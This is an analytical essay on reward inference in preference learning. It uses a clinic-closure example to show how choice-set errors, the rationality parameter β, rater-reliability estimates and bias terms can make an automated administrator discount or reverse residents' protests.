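Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied this kind of error, in which a robot is wrong about the options a person had. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because she didn't notice the cheaper one. A robot that assumes she saw both will conclude that she likes flashy packaging and paying more.

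They classify the errors by two features. The letter in each class name shows whether the best option across both sets was open to the person (A) or existed only in the robot's model (B). The number shows whether the robot's set is too small (1), too large (2) or partly overlaps with the real one (3).

In Freedman and colleagues' experiments, a simulated person showed a robot a path across a 20 × 20 grid with patches of lava and a goal in one corner. The robot was given the value of the goal and had to infer how the person felt about lava and each extra step. The person picked the best path in her real choice set, while the robot assumed Boltzmann choice from its own version of the set. They ran 24 random cases of each class across four grids. They measured regret as the reward lost relative to a robot given the real choice set, so negative regret means the error happened to help.

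| Class | Options the robot assumed | Was the best option open to the person? | Usual effect on the robot's confidence | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Only some of the real ones | Yes | Too confident | 0.04 |
| A2 | All the real ones and some others | Yes | Not confident enough | −0.04 |
| A3 | Some of the real ones and some others | Yes | Too confident | −0.001 |
| B2 | All the real ones and some others | No | Not confident enough | 0.228 |
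| B3 | Some of the real ones and some others | No | No clear direction | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every class, because most errors were too small to change what the robot did. A few cases with very high regret, the worst at 24.7, produced the high average for B3. Swapping the two choice sets turns A1 into A2 and A2 into A1. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected regret is zero if the person would choose the same path from either set and each set is equally likely to be the real one.

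They also tested a more realistic bias in a fifth grid. The simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, because people tend to think of a goal as the place to stop. She therefore overlooked a path that avoided all the lava but didn't reach the goal, and showed the robot a long path that crossed some lava. The robot assumed that she had considered the safer path and rejected it. This small mistake led to a regret of 0.666. A resident could have a similar blind spot if she thinks only of complaining to the clinic and not of the council's budget consultation.

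In the worst case, the robot learns the opposite of the truth. This happened in class B3 when the person had only bad paths to choose from and picked the least bad, but the robot's choice set contained nothing worse than the path she picked. The robot concluded that she wanted long routes and lava. An administrator could make this mistake if it built its choice set from a register of complaints and protests, because the set would then include the +2 form and protest but not staying home. A harmed resident who doesn't know about the form can only protest or stay home. If she protests, she has picked the better of her two options, but the model treats protest as the worse of the two in its choice set. With β = 1.8, the likelihood ratio is 0.17, and her protest lowers the probability of harm to 0.04.

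Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large choice set, since this makes the harmless class A2 more likely and B3 less likely. A designer should be careful about applying this advice to protest, because adding the complaints form to a model that already contained both real options is a B2 error, and it was enough to cancel the protest's value as evidence or reverse its meaning. Their experiments were also an early simulation with mostly random choice sets, which they acknowledge are unrealistic.

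Some newer reward-learning research still fixes the choice set in advance. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) keeps the two options from Jeon and colleagues' off-switch example, so a person who didn't know about the switch would seem content with what the robot was doing.

### Finding out which options people had

Agarwal and Somaini (2025) studied the same problem in *Demand Analysis under Latent Choice Constraints*, using data on kidney dialysis in California, where clinics can turn patients away. They estimate that patients had a 59.1% chance of being accepted at their first choice. An analyst who ignored these refusals would conclude that the largest facilities were the most desirable, when many patients were there because another clinic had turned them away.

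Agarwal and Somaini needed two sources of variation to separate what patients wanted from what they could get. A facility's unusually high caseload affects whether it accepts a patient, but they assume it doesn't affect whether the patient wants to go there. The distance from a patient's home affects how much she wants a facility but not whether it accepts her. They prove that their general model needs both sources unless the analyst makes stronger assumptions.

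For the clinic, an outage of the complaints website could serve the same purpose as caseload, because it changes what residents can do but probably not what they want. How far residents live from the clinic could indicate how much the closure matters to them. But if the protest takes place outside the clinic, distance also affects how easily they can attend, so it no longer separates what they want from what they can do.

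An administrator that decides which options people see also makes their choices harder to interpret. Wang (2026), in *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus*, imagines a food-delivery app that adds an expensive sushi restaurant mainly to the feeds of sushi lovers. Nobody orders from it, but 90% of the people who see it order from a cheaper sushi restaurant, compared with 10% of those who don't see it. The difference arises because the app sorted people by taste, but it looks as if the expensive restaurant makes the cheaper one more attractive. Wang proves that this kind of sorting can make rational people produce any pattern of choices, however irrational it looks.

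A government app could show an "object to this decision" button mainly to people it expects to object. Those people would object more often, and an administrator might blame the button for causing the opposition. Wang's method needs a record of which options each person saw and how often the app showed each set. In the restaurant example, these records show that between 45% and 50% of all users would choose the cheaper sushi restaurant if everyone saw all three options.

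Past behaviour can help fill gaps in the record. *Consistent estimation in logit models using historical choices as practical consideration set* (2026) proves that a person's earlier choices can stand in for her real choice set if she follows a Boltzmann-type model and her choice probabilities stay the same over time. A resident who has complained online before evidently knew how to do so. But the method would leave protest out of the choice set for somebody who has never objected to anything.

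Harm can sometimes be measured without knowing the choice set. Bhattacharya and Martin (2026) prove in *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare* that the compensation people would need for a price change can be calculated from demand alone, provided that the change doesn't affect which options they consider. The paper extends the analysis to options that disappear, as the clinic would. An administrator could in principle use this approach to estimate harm from residents' use of health services instead of their protests. However, this would require data on how demand varies with prices and incomes, and a free clinic has no prices.

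### How much silence should count

In the Boltzmann model, staying home is also a choice, so an administrator that counts protests should also count the people who did not protest. Suppose 1,000 of the town's 100,000 residents protest and 99,000 stay home, with β = 1.8. If the closure either harms everyone or helps everyone, and residents decide independently in either case, the natural logarithms of their likelihood ratios can be added. A positive total favours harm and a negative one favours help. The starting odds of 1 to 4 contribute only −1.39.

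If protesting is free, a protest has a likelihood ratio of 6.05 and a silence has a ratio of 1/6.05, or 0.165. Each silent resident exactly cancels one protester:

1,000 × 1.8 − 99,000 × 1.8 = −176,400

The administrator becomes practically certain that the closure helps. But protesting takes time and may cost people wages or put them at risk. Suppose these costs add up to 3 units. Protesting is now worth 1 − 3 = −2 to a resident if the closure harms her and −1 − 3 = −4 if it helps her. The model predicts that 2.66% of residents will protest in the first case and 0.075% in the second. A protest has a likelihood ratio of about 36, while a silence has a ratio of about 0.974:

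1,000 × 3.574 − 99,000 × 0.0262 = about +979

The same turnout now makes the administrator practically certain that the closure causes harm.

| Cost of protesting | Ratio of one protest | Ratio of one silence | Protesters needed to balance the silence | Total with 1,000 protesters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.05 | 0.165 | 50,000 | −176,400 |
| 1 | 18.8 | 0.514 | about 18,500 | −63,019 |
| 2 | 31.5 | 0.862 | about 4,120 | −11,247 |
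| 2.8 | 35.3 | 0.963 | about 1,040 | −135 |
| 3 | 35.7 | 0.974 | about 730 | +979 |
| 4 | 36.4 | 0.996 | about 120 | +3,162 |

Raising the cost of protesting makes each protest stronger evidence, but it weakens silence as evidence even more. When the cost rises from 2.8 to 3, the administrator goes from near-certainty that the closure helps to near-certainty that it harms. No designer could know the cost that precisely. Assuming that residents act independently also exaggerates the totals, because residents influence one another.

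An auditor should check the turnout the model predicted as well as the actual turnout. With a cost of 3, the model predicts about 2,660 protesters if the closure harms residents and about 75 if it helps them. A turnout of 1,000 would be extremely unlikely in either case, so the administrator's certainty comes from comparing two explanations that both fit badly.

Some people had no way to protest that they would have considered, and the designer should remove protest from their choice set. If only 1,500 residents could have protested, and could have done so without any burden, then 1,000 protested and 500 stayed silent. The silence of the other 98,500 is not evidence, and the total is (1,000 − 500) × 1.8 = +900. If 2,000 residents could have protested, the total would be zero.

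*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar problem in training chatbots. A user who copies an answer probably likes it, but a user who doesn't copy it may like it too. The paper's method, tested on simulated feedback, therefore estimates separately whether users like an answer and whether they would act on that opinion. An administrator could likewise make separate estimates of whether a resident is harmed and whether she would object if she were.

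Silence becomes more informative if the same people speak up about other things. *From Novel Combinations to Informative Absence* (2026) models someone learning which expressions a language allows. The learner starts 80% confident that an expression is allowed, then fails to hear it on 16 occasions. Confidence falls only to 69.5% if related expressions never came up in 12 earlier observations, but to 4% if they came up in six of the 12. By analogy, silence about the clinic is more informative in a town that recently protested against a library closure than in one that never protests.

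### Why people who object stay silent

In *Sparks and prairie fires*, an influential account of hidden opposition, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) distinguishes a person's private preference, which she would express in a secret ballot, from the preference she expresses in public. He calls a difference between the two *preference falsification*. In his model, people weigh the social rewards and punishments for taking a side against the discomfort of misrepresenting themselves. They ignore their effect on the outcome because one person's effect is tiny.

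The social rewards for joining the opposition grow with its expected size. A small event that makes the opposition look larger can therefore bring out people who had objected all along, and they in turn encourage others. Kuran uses this to explain why revolutions surprise even their leaders. A CIA study described Iran as an island of stability sixteen months before its monarchy fell.

In the clinic case, therefore, the burden of protesting can change when nothing else has. If the closure harms residents and the burden of protesting is 4 units, the model predicts that about 450 of the 100,000 will protest. If seeing others protest reduces the burden to 2, it predicts about 14,000. If the closure *helps* residents and the burden is 2, it again predicts about 450. A turnout of 450 can therefore indicate that the closure harms residents if they are afraid to object, or that it helps them if they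 are less afraid.

Asking people directly whether they are afraid may not reveal how risky protest is for them either. When asked directly in a survey in China, only 8% of respondents cited fear of repression as a reason for not protesting, according to the University of Southern California's Dornsife College. The figure rose to about 40% when the researchers used a list experiment, in which people report how many statements they agree with but not which ones.

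People also stay silent where the danger is much smaller. Healthwatch England (2025), which represents patients, found that 24% of people had experienced poor care from the National Health Service (NHS) in the past year. Of those, 56% took no action and only 9% made a formal complaint. According to Healthwatch Trafford's *NHS complaints system lets people down, warns patient champion* (2025), the sample contained 2,650 adults who had experienced poor care.

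In Healthwatch Northumberland's *A pain to complain*, 34% of those who didn't complain thought the NHS wouldn't use their complaint to improve services, and 30% thought it wouldn't consider the matter serious enough. The Independent reported that 19% of those who had received poor care didn't know how to complain. Healthwatch told the newspaper that many feared a complaint would affect their ongoing care.

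A designer might use the 9% figure to set the cost of protesting. With β = 1.8, a cost of about 2.3 gives a harmed resident a 9% chance of protesting. The total for 1,000 protesters is then about −5,600, which favours closure, so a realistic allowance for silence doesn't guarantee that the protesters prevail. But the 9% figure covers formal complaints about care people had already received. The likelihood ratio also depends on how many satisfied people complain, which the figure doesn't show.

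How hard it is to report a problem also varies within a town. *Graph-Based Prediction Models for Data Debiasing* (2025) points out that a count of reports alone cannot separate the number of incidents from people's tendency to report them. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022) avoids this problem by using duplicate reports. Once someone has reported a fallen tree, the city knows it exists, so the rate of further reports shows how readily the neighbours report things. In New York and Chicago, this rate differed substantially between areas, along socioeconomic lines. *Scaling the Queue* (2026), a study of New York building complaints, warns that areas with few recorded defects are not necessarily safer.

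An administrator could use duplicate reports of problems such as fallen trees to estimate how readily each neighbourhood objects, though people who report these problems may still be afraid to oppose the government. It could also make the opposite mistake of treating every silence as hidden opposition. *On the measurement of preference falsification using nonresponse rates* describes proposals to estimate falsification from how often people skip survey questions, but people may also skip them because they have no opinion.

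### What to record for each option

The designer should keep a record for every option in the human model, including staying home, and for each group of residents whose situation differs.

| What to record | Example from the clinic case |
|---|---|
| Whether residents could use the option | The form is online only, and some residents have no internet access |
| Whether they knew about it | The share who can name the form when asked |
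| Whether they had already used it, and what happened | A complaint last month that received no reply |
| What it cost them, in the same units as the stakes | A morning's wages, or fear of worse treatment |
| What they could expect it to achieve | How often past complaints changed a decision |
| Who saw the option, and who decided that | The app showed the button only to some users |
| How many people the model expects to choose it under harm and under help | 2,660 and 75 protesters at a cost of 3 |
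| The source and date of each entry | A survey, a usage log or the designer's guess |

If an entry is a guess, the designer can run the calculation with and without the option, or with higher and lower estimates of its burden on residents. If the decision changes, someone needs to ask residents about the entry before the administrator acts. Freedman and colleagues similarly suggest that a robot could check its assumed choice set with the person whenever her choice looks implausible.

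## Setting how much of a protest counts as noise

Once the designer has settled what residents could have done, the rationality parameter β sets how much of what they did counts as noise. In the two-option clinic case, one protest can stop the closure only if β is above ln 4, or about 1.39. The designer can use one β for everybody or vary it by kind of protest, person or act. Varying it may describe people better, but it also gives the administrator more ways to discount a particular objector.

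### From one β for everybody to one for every act

A single fixed value of β is the easiest to audit, and it gives a regular objector the same weight as a first-time one. But it also gives an accidental click on a petition website the same weight as an evening at a public meeting. If the designer sets β at 1.8 and the administrator counts only objections, two accidental clicks raise its estimate of the probability of harm from 0.20 to 0.90.

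*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* argues for a separate β for each kind of feedback, because people find some kinds harder to give than others. The researchers estimated β in a calibration phase, giving a simulated person four known reward functions in turn and collecting five pieces of feedback on each. When the feedback was very noisy, the fitted β led to much better inferences than the default of 1. They then tried the method on seven real people, who steered through a grid with deliberately slippery controls and also chose between pairs of paths. Fitting β improved the inferences from steering but made little difference to those from the choices between paths, where people rarely made mistakes.

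For the clinic, this approach might mean a low β for one-click petitions and a higher one for letters and marches. The designer should check who uses each channel. If residents with young children or night shifts can only object online, a low β for clicks discounts their objections along with the accidental clicks.

Another option is to give each person their own β, since people differ in how much they know and how much care they take. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) assumes that each person's β is known in advance. In *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) use paid workers' choices between pairs of items to estimate both each worker's β and each item's value. Their β ranges from −1 for a worker who reliably picks the worse item to 1 for an ideal worker, with 0 for one who answers at random.

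This method assumes that an item has the same value for everyone, so that workers differ only in reliability. That is reasonable for judging which of two photographs is sharper, but a clinic is worth more to some residents than to others. A resident with little at stake would look the same as an unreliable one.

A person's choices can still be informative when β is low. *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023) gives an example in which a noisy adviser is sometimes more informative than a nearly perfect one, because the noisy adviser's error rate shows how far apart two options are in value. In the clinic case, almost all residents with β = 50 would protest whether the closure harmed them by 1 unit or 2. With β = 1, about 73% would protest if the harm were 1 unit and 88% if it were 2, so turnout would indicate how bad the harm is.

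The most fine-grained methods set β separately for each act, or for each feature that the person was weighing. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) lowers β for a single judgement if an AI judge rates it as probably biased. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) splits each answer into features. A robot tells the person which features to compare, then sets β to 0 for all the others. Similarly, a signature on a petition about bus connections would be evidence about journeys to the new health centre and not about the quality of its doctors. The objection still counts, but only as evidence about what the signer was considering, so the designer has to know what that was.

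### What happens when the guess is too low

If a designer can't estimate β accurately, *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* recommends guessing low. If people make no mistakes, the true reward function remains a best-fitting explanation of their choices whatever β the robot assumes. If they do make mistakes, a high β makes the robot overconfident, and the probability it assigns to a mistaken choice under the true reward function shrinks exponentially as β rises. A low β keeps the robot's beliefs close to where they started.

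But an administrator with a plan starts out favouring it. Suppose the administrator faces 100 decisions like the clinic closure, 20 of them harmful, and each affects one resident who can protest or stay home. The table shows the average number of mistakes of each kind.

| Residents' real β | β the administrator assumes | Harmful decisions that go ahead | Helpful decisions that it drops |
|---|---|---|---|
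| 1.8 | 1.8 | 3 | 11 |
| 1.8 | 0.2 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 1.8 | 9 | 36 |

Guessing too high causes more mistakes, 45 compared with 20. But when the administrator guesses too low, every mistake is a harmful decision that goes ahead, and no single protest can stop it. The advice to guess low therefore suits a robot with no initial opinion better than an administrator that needs a reason to change its mind. A designer who follows it should at least compare the two kinds of mistake, including who would suffer from each.

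### How frequent objectors lose their weight

An administrator with a separate β for each resident has to estimate it from something, and the most convenient data are her past protests. Suppose it looks at the decisions that it scored as beneficial and finds that she protested against a share p of them. In the two-option model, a resident whom a decision helps will protest with probability 1/(e^β + 1). Setting this equal to p gives:

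e^β = (1 − p) / p

β = ln((1 − p) / p)

The likelihood ratio of her next protest is e^β, which equals (1 − p)/p. If she protested against one decision in ten, the ratio is 9 and her next protest will stop the closure. At three in ten the ratio is 2.3, which is too low to stop it. At five in ten it is 1, so the administrator treats her protest as noise. Above five in ten, β is negative and her protest counts in favour of the decision.

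The calculation does not test whether the administrator scored the decisions correctly. Suppose the resident makes no mistakes, and three in ten of the decisions the administrator scored as beneficial harmed her. She protests against only those three. The administrator counts the protests as errors, estimates that she is right 70% of the time, and closes the clinic over her objection. If it had misjudged only one decision in ten for an equally accurate neighbour, the neighbour's protest would have a ratio of 9. So the residents whom the administrator misjudges most often are the least able to correct it.

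She may have no way to restore the weight of her protests, because the administrator carries out only decisions it scores as beneficial, and any protest that doesn't change the score counts as another error on her record. If she knows this, she has a reason to object to fewer than one decision in five, which keeps her ratio above 4. But if the administrator counts silence as evidence, it will treat her silence about harmful decisions as approval.

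A more careful administrator would allow for mistakes in its own scores. Suppose it gives each past decision the same 20% chance of having harmed her that it gives the closure. If she picks the option that serves her better with probability q, she can be expected to protest against a share 0.2q + 0.8(1 − q) of the decisions. Setting this share equal to p gives q = (0.8 − p)/0.6, and the likelihood ratio is q/(1 − q).

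| Share of decisions she protested against | Ratio if the scores count as certain | Ratio if each decision had a 20% chance of harming her |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | no upper limit |
| 0.2 | 4 | no upper limit |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.43 | 0.2 |

If the administrator allows for doubt, a protest from a resident who objects to three decisions in ten can now stop the closure. Allowing for doubt doesn't help a resident who objects to half of all decisions, and it makes things worse for one who objects to most of them. The 20% is the administrator's assumption. An accurate resident would object to half of all decisions if half of them harmed her neighbourhood.

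Systems that learn rewards and reliability together can behave the same way. In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) train simulated robots on preferences from several experts and give each expert a trust value that works like β. Experts who agree with the current reward model gain trust. Those who consistently disagree end up with negative trust, so the system reverses their answers, which recovers useful information when the expert is a saboteur.

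However, Hosseini and colleagues point out that the data cannot rule out the negated pair, in which every reward and every trust value changes sign. The version the system learns depends on which side is larger early in training, when all experts have equal weight. In their synthetic tests, the method found the right version about 99% of the time when most experts were reliable. A town has no such guarantee. A minority that loses from most decisions will consistently disagree with everyone else even if none of its members is wrong, and a system built this way would count their protests as support.

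### The same pattern in pooled human labels

The statistics behind these methods go back to *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979), which estimates how often people make errors when compiling patient records, even when nobody knows the patient's true response. The method starts with a rough guess at each true answer, such as the most common one. It estimates each rater's error rates against those guesses, uses the error rates to improve the guesses, and repeats until the results settle. Researchers now use it widely to combine labels from many people into training data for AI.

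The method assumes that each question has one true answer. Suppose 100 residents say whether each of 20 past decisions harmed them, and all of them answer accurately. The 80 who live in the town centre report harm from six decisions. The 20 who live on the outskirts report harm from the same six and from eight others. The method takes the centre's answers as the truth, so it counts those eight reports as false alarms among the 14 decisions it treats as harmless, a rate of 57%. The outlying residents reported all six of the harms it recognises, so the likelihood ratio of an objection from one of them is 1/0.57, or 1.75. Such an objection would raise the probability of harm in the clinic case only to 0.30.

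In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) measured this effect in simulation. They created 150 raters, 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority group, and collected five labels for each of 500 items. On some items the groups held different true opinions, and some raters answered at random part of the time. A simple majority vote, Dawid and Skene's method and three related methods all recovered the majority's opinions accurately, but they became less accurate for the minority as the share of divisive items grew. Ivey and colleagues warn that someone using these methods could mistake good raters who disagree for poor ones.

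Real labels provide some evidence that disagreement isn't just carelessness. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) studied posts that some raters called hateful and others only offensive. Raters also highlighted the words that justified their choice. Pairs who chose different labels overlapped in their highlighting about as much as pairs who agreed (0.59 and 0.57 on average). The raters who disagreed had apparently focused on the same words but drawn the line between offensive and hateful in different places. The study had three raters per post and no information about their backgrounds, so it could not establish whether culture or personal interpretation explained the difference.

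Quality checks can make the problem worse. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) points out that a project scores higher on the standard measures of agreement between raters when it removes the people who disagree. An administrator that reported rising agreement among residents as a sign of better data could likewise produce that agreement by discounting the objectors.

### Models that keep the disagreement

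Other models treat a split in people's answers as a sign that people differ. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a person's choices but is missing from the model's data. Hidden context can be who the person is, what she knows, which goal she had in mind or a passing error. They prove that if a standard method fits one set of values to everyone's pairwise choices, it ranks the options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often people prefer it to the others, regardless of how strongly they prefer it.

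The clinic case has two options, so Borda count is the same as a majority vote. Suppose that closing the clinic gives 80% of residents a gain of 1 unit each and the other 20% a loss of 10 units each. The average effect is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2, a loss. If each resident says whether she wants the clinic closed, 80% say yes. A Boltzmann model with β = 1 fits this split perfectly by giving closure the same advantage for every resident, ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. The model therefore treats closure as a gain for everyone and the objections of the 20% who would lose heavily as mistakes, which count as noise.

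Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example like this, in which a college-advice chatbot learns to say less about a grant for poorer students because most of its users are well off. They also show that the standard method can be harmless, since it generally ranks options by their average value when the hidden factors add the same kind of random variation to every option. The problem arises when the variation depends on the option, as it does if only some residents rely on the clinic. They prove that, in that case, no method that uses only pairwise choices can always recover the average. They also don't think the average is always the right target, because it can give great influence to the people with the most extreme preferences.

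Their alternative is to estimate a range of values for each option. They tested it on ratings of chatbot answers, where some raters judged helpfulness and others judged harmlessness. In one version, the information available to the model explained 89% of the variation in value when it was trained on the helpfulness ratings alone, 77% when it was trained on the harmlessness ratings alone, and 53% when the two were mixed without labels. A drop like this is a sign that something important is missing from the data. For the clinic, it could be where people live or whether they have a car. A low fitted β can also be a sign that the model leaves out something people care about.

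Researchers since then have mostly tried to model the missing differences. In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 110 works, Xu and Jurgens (2026) describe a shift from looking for one true label to predicting how people will divide. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) describes shared research competitions that now score systems on how closely they predict the split in people's answers. *AllotNet* (2026), a model of judgements about humanitarian aid, learns several sets of values and weights them using observed background variables. Its test case is a synthetic population.

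NUTMEG stays closer to Dawid and Skene's method. It assumes one true answer per group and also estimates how often each rater answers at random. In the simulations, its estimates of raters' reliability had a correlation of 0.81 with the real values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, an extension of Dawid and Skene's method. But NUTMEG needs enough data on each group. Five labels per item were enough for 92% accuracy on the minority's opinions when the minority made up 30% of raters, but even 15 were too few when it made up 10%. On real data, NUTMEG improved predictions of what people consider polite but made no significant difference for what they consider offensive.

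The choice of groups matters too. Xu and Jurgens report that demographic attributes explain disagreement well in some tasks and poorly in others. A model that groups residents by age and sex could miss the difference between those who own a car and those who don't, and would again treat that difference as noise. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) instead groups people by how often they agree with one another. This could identify residents of the town's outskirts as a group without anyone naming them beforehand.

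Protests alone may not be enough to find the groups, because residents choose between only two options, protesting or staying home. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), identifying hidden types of people requires rankings of at least three options. A council would learn more about how residents' interests differ if it asked them to rank closure, shorter opening hours and a mobile clinic. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) adds a different kind of evidence, the time people take to choose, but its model in effect gives everybody the same β.

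### When a low weight is justified

Some people do answer carelessly, and giving their answers full weight makes the results worse. Shejole and colleagues list lack of knowledge, lack of effort and wanting to maximize hourly pay among the reasons for poor work on crowdsourcing platforms. In their experiments, estimating each worker's reliability made the results much more robust when there were many spammers.

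*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) compared Dawid and Skene's method with a majority vote in a simulation. When some raters were deliberately wrong, the method recovered the correct category for six to seven more items in every hundred. The advantage was still 3.0 to 3.5 items in every hundred when no rater was deliberately wrong. The simulation gave each item one correct category, which is the situation the method was designed for.

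Removing noise helps even models that preserve disagreement. Ivey and colleagues found that a model trained on every individual rating in the politeness data did worse than one trained on NUTMEG's cleaned labels. An administrator that discounted nothing would also make it easy for a few careless people to outweigh careful ones.

How far this applies to protest depends on the effort involved. A paid rater earns more by clicking quickly, but a resident who gives up an evening to stand outside the clinic gains nothing by doing it at random. Random input is much more likely in a one-click poll or a web form that people open by mistake. The administrator can ask people to confirm online objections, and can remove duplicates, without judging who is reliable.

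### Estimating reliability from something other than agreement

The administrator should estimate people's reliability from questions with known answers, never from the disputed decision or its own scores for past decisions. Crowdsourcing projects often mix such questions with real ones. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) uses them to check how committed raters are to the task.

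A council could use the calibration method that gives people a known goal. It could describe an invented household, including its income, its illnesses and its lack of a car, and ask volunteers which of two service plans would suit it better. The description determines the right answer, so the test measures whether people understand such plans and read them carefully. Residents will probably take more care over their own clinic than over an invented family's, so the test is more likely to underestimate their reliability than to overestimate it.

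A short test is a poor basis for judging an individual. A resident with β = 1.8 picks the better option 86% of the time, but she has about a 16% chance of getting seven or fewer out of ten questions right. A score of seven would lower her estimated ratio from 6.05 to 2.3. It is safer to estimate one β for each kind of protest, or to pull each person's estimate towards the overall average. Xu and Jurgens cite a comparison of rating models in which the second method worked best.

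The designer should also ask whose judgments the method treats as correct. *VGGSounder* (2025), a dataset of labelled videos, ties Dawid and Skene's method to a trusted set of items that five people had labelled independently. It also starts with a strong assumption that the project's own experts are reliable. That makes sense for deciding whether a dog is barking in a video. If a council made a similar assumption about its planners' views on whether closures help people, it would be judging residents by how much they agree with the planners.

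Asking the same person the same question twice measures noise without an answer key. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) separates repeated answers from one user, which vary around that user's preference, from answers by new users, whose preferences may differ. Xu and Jurgens cite a study in which raters gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks. If a person independently picks the better of two options with probability q each time, her two answers differ with probability 2q(1 − q). Setting this to 0.25 gives q = 0.85, or a β of about 1.76 in the clinic case. One protest would then have a ratio of 5.8, enough to stop the closure.

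That figure comes from labelling text, not from studying protesters, but it shows how a designer could replace a guess with data. The equation has a second solution, q = 0.15, which is the perverse planner again, and the designer has to exclude it by assumption. Measuring consistency also can't detect a bias that affects both answers equally.

Whatever the method, the administrator's reports should describe the result correctly. *E³mo-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI systems recognise emotions, fits a reliability value for each human rater and states that this value is a model estimate, not an independent measure of accuracy. If an administrator's dashboard labels a resident "60% accurate", an official will probably read the label as a fact about her.

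The last safeguard is a floor under β, which stops any estimate from reducing a protest's weight to zero or reversing its meaning. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025), which combines clinicians' judgements about mental healthcare, keeps a similar parameter for each clinician between 0.5 and 2.0. These limits preserve most of the differences between clinicians and stop the model from resolving contradictions by giving a clinician an extreme value.

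In the clinic case, the choice of floor determines how many independent protesters it takes to stop the closure, even if the administrator has the lowest possible opinion of each one. The table does not include the people who stayed home.

| Floor under β | Lowest possible ratio of one protest | Protesters needed to stop the closure |
|---|---|---|
| None, with β at 0 | 1 | no number is enough |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 14 |
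| 0.2 | 1.22 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 3 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 2 |
| 1.4 | 4.06 | 1 |

A higher floor protects sincere objectors, but it also means that fewer careless objectors are needed to stop a good decision. The floor should apply to each person, not each submission, or one person could reach the required number by sending the same form 14 times. Because the required number also depends on the starting odds and the assumed stakes, the designer should recalculate the table for each type of decision.

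## Deciding which objections are treated as biases

A designer who sets β low treats a protest as a random slip. A bias instead pushes people in one direction, so many of them would oppose the closure even if it helped them. The simplest way to put a bias into the Boltzmann model is to add a fixed amount, b, to the value of protesting. Because b belongs to the planner and not to the reward function, it changes the model's predictions of what residents will do but not what counts as good for them.

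### A push towards protesting against any change

Suppose the designer thinks that residents dislike change of any kind and sets b at 3. Protesting is then worth 1 + 3 = 4 to a resident if the closure harms her and −1 + 3 = 2 if it helps her, while staying home is still worth 0. With β = 1.8:

P(protest if the closure harms) = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.8 × 4)) = 0.999

P(protest if the closure helps) = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.8 × 2)) = 0.973

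A protest has a likelihood ratio of 1.03, so the probability of harm stays at 0.20. Silence becomes strong evidence that the closure helps, because under the model almost nobody would stay home if the closure harmed them. One silent resident lowers the probability of harm from 0.20 to 0.007, and it takes about 136 protesters to bring it back to 0.20.

| Push towards protest (b) | Chance of protest under harm / under help | Ratio of one protest | Probability of harm after one protest | Ratio of one silence |
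|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86% / 14% | 6.05 | 0.60 | 0.165 |
| 0.5 | 94% / 29% | 3.24 | 0.45 | 0.089 |
| 1 | 97% / 50% | 1.95 | 0.33 | 0.053 |
| 2 | 99.5% / 86% | 1.16 | 0.22 | 0.032 |
| 3 | 99.9% / 97% | 1.03 | 0.20 | 0.028 |

A much smaller value of b has the same effect on the decision. Once b exceeds about 0.33, a single protest can no longer stop the closure.

Setting a minimum value for β does not protect against this. With b = 3, the ratio of a protest stays at or below 1.21 for every value of β, and a perfectly reliable resident with this push would protest every time. An auditor who checks only β can therefore miss the part of the model that cancels protest.

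Turnout is one way to check the model. In a town of 100,000, the model with b = 3 predicts about 97,000 protesters even if the closure helps. If only 1,000 people turn up, the model is wrong. The designer might reply that the trouble of protesting keeps people home, but that trouble subtracts from the push, and a push of 3 minus 3 for the trouble brings back the original ratio of 6.05. A bias that everyone shares can explain protest away only if the push exceeds the trouble by a wide margin, and the model would then predict that most of the town protests against a closure that helped them.

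A bias confined to a few people passes this check. Suppose one resident in a hundred has a push of 3 and finds protesting effortless, while the other 99 have no bias and protesting takes them an effort of 3. The likelihood ratio of a protest from an unknown resident falls from 35.7 to 3.5, which is too low for one protest to stop the closure. The model predicts about 1,050 protesters if the closure helps and 3,630 if it harms, so a turnout of 1,000 now counts as evidence that the closure helps. Officials who say that the same people complain about everything are making this assumption. An auditor can check the records to see whether the same 1,000 people protested against earlier decisions.

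### When a bias makes behaviour more informative

A bias doesn't always weaken the evidence, as the earlier example of the optimist near the hole showed. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan tested which biases can help an observer who knows about them. They altered one part of a perfect planner at a time, making it, for example, short-sighted, over-optimistic, or too confident that it could control chance events. An observer who knew about the alteration then inferred the rewards in 20 randomly generated decision problems, each with 64 possible reward functions. With enough data, every bias except one had some strength at which it gave better results than perfect planning, and optimism gave the best.

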